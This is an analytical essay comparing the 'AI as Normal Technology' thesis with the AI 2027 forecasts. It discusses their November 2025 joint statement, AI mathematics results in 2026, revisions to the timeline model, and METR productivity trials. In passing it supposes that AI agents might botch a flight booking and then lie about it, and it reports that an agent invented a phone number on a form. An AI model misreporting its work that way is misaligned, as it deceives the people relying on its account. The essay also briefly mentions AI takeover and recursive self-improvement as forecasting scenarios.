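Cotra also asked what he would do if a randomised trial showed that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He preferred to control the necessary materials, but could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and openly available models were well behind the best ones. Such evidence would change his policy advice but not his forecast of how quickly AI will spread.

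### RSI and strong AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the RSI condition in a footnote to the September 2025 newsletter, where they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong. In the footnote, they said only which way RSI should shift a reader's view, and they did not define what would count as achieving it.

Using AI in AI research cannot be enough to prove Kapoor and Narayanan wrong, because they wrote in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI already automated a significant portion of that research. They accepted that recursive self-improvement (RSI) might bring unbounded acceleration in AI methods and some sudden effects, even if widespread diffusion remained slow. On that reading, explosive progress in a laboratory would still not settle the argument. They also wanted early warning systems for RSI, which could make RSI a useful test if both sides agreed in advance on what the systems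 should detect.

The strong AGI condition requires both development and deployment by November 2035, so a system that a company kept to itself would not meet it. A theory that is "no longer useful" has not necessarily "failed", because it can be right about AI up to a certain point and stop being useful afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan added that their framework might remain helpful if strong AGI arrived by a more gradual route. This exception follows from their belief that strong AGI needs feedback from the real world, but they did not say how slow that route would have to be.

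A bigger problem is that this condition would be met too late to guide policy. According to a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, the normal-technology authors think new safety laws against catastrophic harms from AGI would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets. If governments follow that advice until someone deploys strong AGI, they will have lost years they could have used to prepare. The weaker conditions, such as a reliable but expensive agent, matter more for policy because they could be met much earlier.

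Kapoor and Narayanan also expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Nobody can confirm this before 2075, though it could be proven wrong much sooner.

### Benchmarks, product launches and declarations of AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay that benchmarks are useful for measuring progress in AI methods, but people mistake this for progress in applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. The exam emphasises legal knowledge over practical skills that are much harder to test in a standardised format, so the score shows little about whether AI can practise law.

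This problem is called poor construct validity, meaning that a test does not measure well what its designers meant it to measure. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), the linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint about benchmarks that supposedly measure understanding. Because of this problem, Kapoor and Narayanan would not conclude that AI could start replacing software engineers even if it resolved the software problems in SWE-bench better than any human.

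Benchmarks cover only the start of the chain from invention to product to adoption. To find out whether a product helps, Narayanan recommends, among other methods, giving it to some people and not to others. To measure adoption, researchers need to know how many people use a product, for how long and for what. AI as Normal Technology dismisses a popular chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, because people need longer than that to change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

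Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to GPT-5, asking how reliable people's evidence had been if an update to one product changed their views about the future of AI. But they also pointed out that its automatic choice of model had dramatically increased the use of thinking models, and they saw the release as part of a wider shift towards building products and encouraging adoption. That shift, they wrote, was highly consistent with AI companies reluctantly accepting that they could not rely on AGI to remove the barriers to diffusion. An industry-wide trend is better evidence than one release, but if this trend can count in favour of the normal-technology thesis, an opposite trend should count against it.

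Narayanan and Kapoor were also sceptical of a May 2026 demonstration in which Google said AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. With three colleagues, they objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention, and that nobody outside the company could inspect the code. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, and they want independent researchers to run more of these long, realistic tests.

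A company's announcement of AGI would not change their minds either. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded and whose use had immediate effects. They expect neither to be true of AGI. If people define AGI by its effects on the economy, they will have to wait for diffusion to find out whether they have built it. Whether a system meets that definition will also depend on what society permits. For example, no AI could do the whole job of a medical researcher if people refuse to let it run large experiments on patients.

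Other definitions of AGI rely on an AI's inner workings, which are hard to observe, or on its test scores, which have the same weakness as other benchmarks. An AI agent could become superhuman at chess just by downloading a chess program. Companies also have strong financial reasons to declare they have reached AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect, so their own strong AGI condition would take even longer to apply.

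In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner agrees that it is time to move on from the term. She proposes instead naming the specific milestone that someone expects to change everything, such as fully automated AI research, and explaining why. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will have sudden effects. Even so, they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents are capable enough to transform a particular field. They wrote that reaching such thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much harder.

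This suggests a sharper test than any in the table, which is to measure how long a field takes to change once AI is good enough to transform it. A delay of decades would support the thesis, and a delay of a year or two in several heavily regulated fields would be strong evidence against it.

### Can anything refute the thesis?

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the causal claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, which gives society many opportunities to shape the results. They wrote that anyone who shares this understanding subscribes to the thesis, whatever specific impacts AI turns out to have. They called it a very weak claim, and it seemed "almost tautological" to the many readers who already shared it implicitly. They thought it was still worth stating because it contradicts the superintelligence worldview,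 which can seem just as obvious to the people who hold it.

If the thesis means only that AI affects the world through its use, no observation could refute it, because even an AI takeover would involve systems that someone had put to work. But the same restatement includes the much stronger claim that AI cannot overcome many outside limits by improving its own design. Evidence could refute that claim, and the danger is that defenders of the thesis will fall back on the weaker claim whenever this seems likely.

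Several readers have had trouble working out exactly what the thesis claims. *AI is Not Normal Technology* complains that Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, but then defend propositions anyway. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* reports that the conversation was surprisingly difficult to turn into separate statements, partly because Narayanan's points depend so much on context. Narayanan also expects AI to automate increasingly large portions of human occupations, which *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* considers highly abnormal, and if "normal" covers that much change, the word rules out very little.

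Scott Alexander, by contrast, treated the essay's claims as ones that could be wrong. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he disputed six of them, including that AI will diffuse slowly, that its progress has speed limits, and that people can control AI without aligning its goals with theirs. He also rejected the prediction about forecasting. He argued that evolution did not select people to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible.

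Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander was talking past them. They define human ability as what people can do with their tools, including AI, rather than what biology alone allows. They also think forecasting is unlike chess, where massive computation gives AI a decisive advantage. They expect a trained team with good data and relatively simple software to be almost as accurate as anyone can be.

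A contest between AI systems and trained teams could test this prediction within months. The reply makes the prediction harder to disprove because it lets teams use the best AI forecaster, and a team that can do so will rarely fall far behind it. The original wording mentions only "simple automated tools", so it is easier to check, although Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a lead would be meaningful.

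Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to the charge that nothing could refute them is that a causal framework can produce predictions without producing a timetable. They wrote that they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper about AI agents by other researchers, takes the framework to imply that agents' success rates will rise smoothly, with no jump when the infrastructure around them improves. *Grounded Scaling* predicts a jump and promises to retract that claim if the data fit a smooth curve. This is a clear test of the paper's own theory, but a weaker test of the normal-technology thesis, which allows for rapid gains in capability.

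Economic data bear more directly on the thesis. Thompson supports it with evidence that employment and wages are still rising even in jobs that recently seemed vulnerable, such as radiology. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept a qualitative change in GDP growth as a good proxy for fundamental economic change, so a sudden acceleration would count against their thesis. Ordinary growth supports it only weakly, because the AI 2027 authors also expect AI to behave like a normal technology until shortly before strong AGI.

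Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. But in the same newsletter they said that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Thompson, for example, accepts their view of the labour market but is much more worried than they are about misuse. It makes more sense to test the two arguments separately, since slow job losses are not evidence about whether attackers have an advantage.

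The thesis is also partly advice. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human choices could still lead to radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027. If companies gave AI unchecked power and a disaster followed, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored their advice, without conceding that their prediction had failed. But they also predicted strong business incentives against deploying AI without adequate oversight, and that prediction would be wrong if many companies profited from leaving AI unsupervised in high-stakes work.

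## The November 2025 joint statement and the evidence both sides set aside

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of AI 2027 and Sayash Kapoor of AI as Normal Technology looked for a disagreement that the next few years could settle, which would be the quickest way to learn which group is right. Both attended a two-day workshop on automated AI research hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as did Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues later wrote that they had wanted to find strongly held disagreements about the near term and were quite surprised to find none.

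Carlini wrote the first draft of a joint statement, drawing on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025. Six of its eleven points concern safety and policy. For example, the five authors agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. The other five points describe what the authors expected from AI.

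### The shared expectations

| Date | What both groups expected | How firmly | Where they still differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | One AI system outscores human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | "Possible" | How much the scores mean for useful work |
| Early 2029 | Strong AGI has not arrived, and the world looks basically as it did in 2025 | Probable | The AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely" |
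| Early 2029 | AI cannot independently discover new science | Probable | No stated difference |
| End of 2029 | AI still cannot reliably do simple tasks such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | No author would be "that surprised" | How long such flaws will last |
| Until strong AGI | AI is mostly a tool and cannot work on its own for long periods; it speeds up research, but not dramatically | Stated without a probability | The AI 2027 authors think AI may stop being "normal" somewhat earlier |

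Only the expectations for early 2029 and for the period before strong AGI could clearly turn out wrong. The other claims are that something is possible or would not surprise the authors much, and events can hardly contradict such claims.

The flight example is about reliability: a system can do well on average and still do far worse than any person in its worst cases. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient departure time but will not send a customer to London instead of Paris. The authors thought that AI in 2029 might still get lost on the airline's website, fail to book anything, and then lie about it.

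### Why the agreement matters for evidence

Both groups expected benchmark records and bungled bookings, so these events favour neither view. Both also expected no strong AGI before 2029, but with very different confidence. The AI 2027 authors, whose medians for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, thought it only somewhat unlikely before 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong AGI has a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 if the AI 2027 view is right and a 1% chance if the normal-technology view is right. An observer who initially gives the AI 2027 view a 30% chance of being right would raise that to 94% if strong AGI arrived before 2029, but lower it only to 21% if it did not. The failure of a shared expectation can therefore be much stronger evidence than its success.

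The same is true of booking flights. The AI 2027 authors thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer. If agents become as reliable as travel agents by 2030, that will favour the fast view. If they are still unreliable in 2029, that will be little evidence for or against either view.

### Where the forecasts differ

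In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint statement did not find one, because the groups still disagreed about what happens as AI takes over AI research. The normal-technology authors had already conceded that recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they were wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* again defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

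They also disagree about the gap between benchmark scores and useful work, though all five accept that it is important. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it is small enough that some benchmarks, such as the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench, are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep outperforming AI at many jobs long after it beats them on the benchmarks. One could measure the gap by the time AI takes to go from matching experts on a benchmark to doing the corresponding job without help. If this usually takes months, AI 2027 is closer to the truth.

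The remaining question is whether progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of the CSET workshop, describes several possibilities. In one, each improvement helps AI automate more of the work, so a productivity gain of 20% grows to tenfold and then far beyond. In another, the slowest parts of the process limit the whole, as in Amdahl's law from computer science. Under that law, if AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process runs 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

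A reader of the joint statement asked about a future in which AI does 60–70% of research tasks while people remain essential for the creative ones. If every task takes equal time and AI does its share 100 times as fast, research speeds up by only 2.5 to 3.3 times. If AI's share then rises to 99%, research runs about 50 times as fast as it did without AI. Both groups could therefore see the same modest acceleration for years and still disagree about whether AI will ever take over the rest. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep discovering new kinds of necessary work that AI cannot yet do, so the share left to people might never shrink to 1%.

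Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not resolve the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, the normal-technology side sees limited general intelligence, while the AI 2027 side sees poor software tools that will soon improve. If AI automates many research tasks, the AI 2027 side sees momentum, while the normal-technology side suspects that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that even automating 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a discontinuity, since people would still do the essential work between tasks. The share of tasks that AI automates is therefore poor evidence against his view, and the speed of progress is better evidence.

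Some of the indicators Toner and colleagues propose could still help. One is whether AI systems need less data to learn a new task as AI research becomes more automated. This would test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that real-world data will limit progress. Another is how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and setting research strategy. But there may be little data on the last of these stages until shortly before full automation.

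### How the expectations fared in 2026

The expectation about benchmarks looked correct within months. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had saturated many prominent benchmarks in the previous two years and was close to saturating many of their replacements.

They also had an agent build a simple phone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000, but it could not find login details the researchers had already given it and made up a phone number for Apple's review form. This mix of competence and strange mistakes is much like what the joint statement described, although one trial cannot show how common it is.

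The statement also claimed that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, and this claim held up much worse. In January 2026, two months after the statement, Wilson Lin at the coding software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents without interruption for a week. They wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code, although it was far from ready for ordinary users. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accepted in May that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The authors could reply that they meant periods of months, or less clearly defined work, but they set no such limit.

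### Did AI discover new science?

The expectation about scientific discovery was supposed to hold until early 2029. Results in mathematics called it into question in 2026, but the three best-known results involved different amounts of human work.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that no arrangement could do much better than those based on a square grid, but the model found some that do. The mathematician Will Sawin estimated, according to The Decoder, that they yield about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This compounds to 22% over 20 doublings, or about a million times as many points.

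According to OpenAI, a general-purpose reasoning model found the proof. People had posed the problem, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto describes the result as "produced autonomously by an AI" and exciting in itself.

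It is harder to tell how much humans contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that smooth solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which they break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. But the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already working on a rival proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did not find their approach entirely on their own.

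The human contribution was clearest for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the function's zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a full proof found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

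Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Alpöge says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and proposed at least one step that Alpöge found astonishing. The difference between August and November does not measure how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, because other things changed too. Alpöge's timeline of the advances begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

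The unit distance result is therefore better evidence that AI can make discoveries independently than the most famous of the three proofs. It came six months after the joint statement and more than two and a half years before early 2029.

On the most natural reading, the expectation failed in May 2026. The authors did not exclude mathematics, and scientists often make discoveries by answering questions that other people asked. But the authors defined neither "science" nor "independently," and the conclusion depends on what those words mean. If science means only the study of nature through observation and experiment, a mathematical proof does not test the claim. If independence includes choosing the question, all three results fall short, because people supplied the problems.

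AI still did badly when the research was less well defined. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources to work on the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them because of poor or artificial data, and they gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. The reviewers knew the submissions were written by AI and may have preferred their own approaches, and there were only two cases. Even so, the experiment suggests that proving a precisely stated conjecture is a different skill from deciding what is worth investigating.

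### What a shared failure shows

Both groups made the same mistake, so it cannot by itself show which of them is right, but it probably favours the fast view somewhat. Strong AGI could by definition discover new science, so anyone who gives it a substantial chance of arriving before 2029 must consider early discovery at least as likely. Narayanan and Kapoor did not have this reason to expect early discovery, though they may have had others. Neither group published a probability.

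Mathematics is also the field where the normal-technology argument about speed limits applies least, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for a laboratory, a customer or a regulator. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, one of the tasks Narayanan had said would impress him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI safety advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, by contrast expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

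The disagreement therefore depends on how much of AI research resembles proving theorems. Making an existing system faster is similar because a computer can measure the improvement. Kirgis and colleagues expect rapid progress on such tasks but doubt that it will lead to broad RSI. If they are wrong, the 2026 results in mathematics will look like an early warning that both groups underestimated.

The failure also shows that opponents can agree and still be wrong. The five authors had much the same information about AI in 2025, and other forecasters missed the pace of mathematics too. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Just before the announcement, the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035, although some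 users had probably not updated their forecasts.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who now dismiss such results and name a new threshold. The same objection would apply to narrowing "science" after the fact to exclude mathematics, unless the change came with a clear prediction about experimental science that could also fail.

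### The promised metrics

At the end of the joint statement, the authors wrote that they were still working together on metrics to tell their two predicted futures apart before either arrived. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published any.

The closest substitute is CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, which began with the App Store experiment. Its 17 founding authors expect different things from AI, but none of them wrote AI 2027. The team gives agents long, realistic tasks and examines records of what they did, which can reveal abilities that benchmarks miss. It planned to run a new test every one or two months. But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small to compare models reliably, and that human help can make it hard to tell how much the agent achieved on its own.

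The study of open-ended research is more relevant to the dispute over RSI, but no AI 2027 author took part in that either. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their known position could influence how they conduct such research. They had recruited collaborators who did not all share their expectations, and they wanted "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

AI companies have begun to publish some of the relevant data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported on its contributors' productivity and on AI's role in development, but has not proposed thresholds at which these figures would trigger limits. Similarly, forecasters can use such figures to decide between the two views only if each group says in advance what it expects, such as how much faster AI progress will be once AI does 90% of research tasks.

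## Why the AI 2027 authors' medians moved later in 2025

By November 2025, the three AI 2027 authors who signed the joint statement all expected strong AGI later than they had in April. They gave both sets of medians in Asterisk and attributed the shift to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, but did not say how much each factor had contributed.

| Author | Median for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median, November 2025 |
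|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a dated history that breaks two of these shifts into smaller steps. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 in August 2025, to 2030 in November and to December 2030 by January. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, to 2035 in November and to the very start of 2035 in January. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as it does in the project's graph, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years in nine months and Lifland's moved three and a half.

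Lifland's forecast for automated coding also moved later. In April, his median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In December, his median for an Automated Coder (AC) was mid-2032. AC is the easier milestone, so his forecast for the same milestone would have moved by somewhat more than two years.

Both men's AGI medians had been moving earlier for years. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022.

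### Why the scenario kept the year 2027

Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because a forecasting argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. He suspected that it persuaded him because gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had been slowing.

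The team considered delaying the story's events by a year. Kokotajlo later explained that a rewrite would have taken a lot of time without changing the story's implications. The authors still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, and noted on the scenario's front page that their medians were somewhat later.

The year therefore came from Kokotajlo's judgement, and the published forecasting model served mostly as a check on it. Errors in the model weaken that check, but they do not show that his judgement was wrong.

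### How the original model produced its dates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. The simpler method extended METR's time-horizon trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

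Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes about 16 doublings. If each doubling took 4.5 months, the 16th would end in 2031. Lifland gave this exponential trend a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that trend, the 16th would end in 2028. He gave the remaining 10% to a trend that slows down.

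The method then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the public does. Finally, it allowed for AI's help with research. Lifland thought AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1, and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. With these speedups, the median of the simulations was August 2027.

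Lifland put more weight on the other method, which started with RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. He and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, then added time for abilities the test doesn't measure, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's estimates gave December 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the same method and got 2032. For example, they thought that learning to work without automatic feedback would take 18 months at the 2024 pace of progress, while Lifland thought it would take six.

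Lifland revised both methods in May 2025 after feedback from a reader, Peter Johnson. The medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030. The largest correction was for diminishing returns, which shifted the simpler method's median by 13 months. The old formula implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast forever. In the new formula, each doubling of the total research done so far brings the same amount of progress.

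AI's help speeds up progress less, and for a shorter time, than the first version of the model assumed, because each doubling of a field's accumulated research takes twice as much work as the last. Suppose a field has accumulated ten years of research. Doubling that total takes ten more years at the old speed, or five at twice the speed. The next doubling requires twenty years' worth of research, so it takes ten years even at twice the speed.

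### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal argued in a long critique that the timelines model was bad and that people should not base life decisions on it. Its main target was the superexponential trend, which reaches an infinite time horizon after ten times the length of its first doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the trend reaches infinity after 45 months, in December 2028.

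The starting horizon doesn't affect that date. An AI that starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes reaches an infinite horizon on the same day. But the date depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for it was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon anywhere between April 2027 and September 2032, before accounting for any speedup from AI.

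The AI Futures Project defended the faster-than-exponential trend in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The group also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. It answered the objection about nanoseconds by arguing that an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time.

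These arguments make it plausible that the trend will eventually bend upwards, but they provide little evidence about whether this will happen before AI automates coding. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he thought his formula was too aggressive at shorter ones. The authors agreed with titotal that many curves fit the past data, but concluded that they should have given the superexponential trend more than 45% probability. Titotal's main objection therefore did not push their forecast later.

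A different objection did move the medians later. titotal ran the model backwards and found that its multiplier for AI's effect on research speed fell below 1 in earlier years, which would mean research was slower than if nobody had used AI. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated between the starting multiplier of 1.1 and the superhuman coder's 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate the excess over 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the excess should be √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, making research 1.87 times as fast. The code instead calculated √(1.1 × 8.5), making it about 3.06 times as fast.

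The model therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research years before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing this bug moved the median later by nine months. Together with the May changes, the fix moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The authors also conceded that they had not made clear that their dates for RE-Bench were judgements informed, but not determined, by the curve they had fitted to past scores. They rejected the charge that the model was too complicated, arguing that a forecaster who leaves out a factor still has to guess its effect. In their first reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but they later edited this to say that it plausibly would.

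titotal was right that the model deserved little trust, since its median moved 27 months within a year of publication. Lifland had not trusted it much either, and had set his own median at 2030 partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes. The corrected model's median ended up close to his, so people who relied on his personal forecast were misled much less than people who relied on the original model.

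### The December 2025 model

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's trend, with adjustments for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that doublings become easier.
2. **Automating research taste.** This stage runs from an AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's judgement already is when the stage begins, and how quickly that judgement improves.
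3. **The resulting feedback.** AI now does all the research that improves AI. In some simulations it reaches superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion fizzles out until companies have more computing power.

The new model also has weaker feedback in the last stage. In the old model's median case, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. Doubling times shrank at least that fast in only 17% of the new model's simulations.

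The delay to coding automation, however, comes from the first stage. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder on the superexponential trend and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031, roughly five years later than the first date and three years later than the second. The project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

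| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedups from AI before it automates coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for growth in time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The two years attributed to smaller speedups include both the correction for diminishing returns and lower estimates of how much AI helps before full automation. Fixing the bug caused about half of the reduction in those estimates, and a more pessimistic assumption about how AI's help grows caused the other half.

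The change in the last row corrects an important omission. In the old model, labour was the only input to software progress, so faster coders meant proportionally faster progress.

New data explain little of the five-year shift. The project attributes 0.6 years, or 12%, to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than its earlier settings had predicted. That figure may be too high, because the calculation leaves out the strong result from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. The other changes may also reflect some new information, but the project describes them mainly as better modelling.

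By December, the corrections from May and the bug fix had already moved the old method's median by 27 months, nearly half of the five-year shift.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjusted the new model's output. With Lifland's settings, the model's median for an AC was late 2030, and he added about a year and a half for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. For AGI, he chose a date about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with automating the wider economy.

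Kokotajlo felt that an AC could not be more than five years away, but he thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, keeping its median and widening the range on both sides. His date still depended heavily on the superexponential trend. When he replaced it with an exponential one and changed nothing else, his AC date moved five years later, to 2034. The exponential trend gave 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data. The choice of a superexponential trend, which titotal had criticised, could therefore still move the forecast by as much as all the improvements in the table combined.

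### METR's trials with experienced developers

In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift". "Downlift" evidently refers to METR's randomised trial from the same month, in which AI tools slowed developers down.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7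 Sonnet.

In the trial, the developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%. One of the 16 developers reports on the blog domenic.me that the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is roughly 2% to 40%.

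Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, so they warned that AI might still help other developers, or help the same ones once it improved. METR (2025) thought the finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up was much more robust. This matters for forecasts of AI progress because much of the evidence that AI speeds up work inside AI companies comes from asking employees.

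METR started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that developers returning from the original trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The AI 2027 authors later cited these results as speed uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04.

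Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it described its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase because of bias in who took part (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

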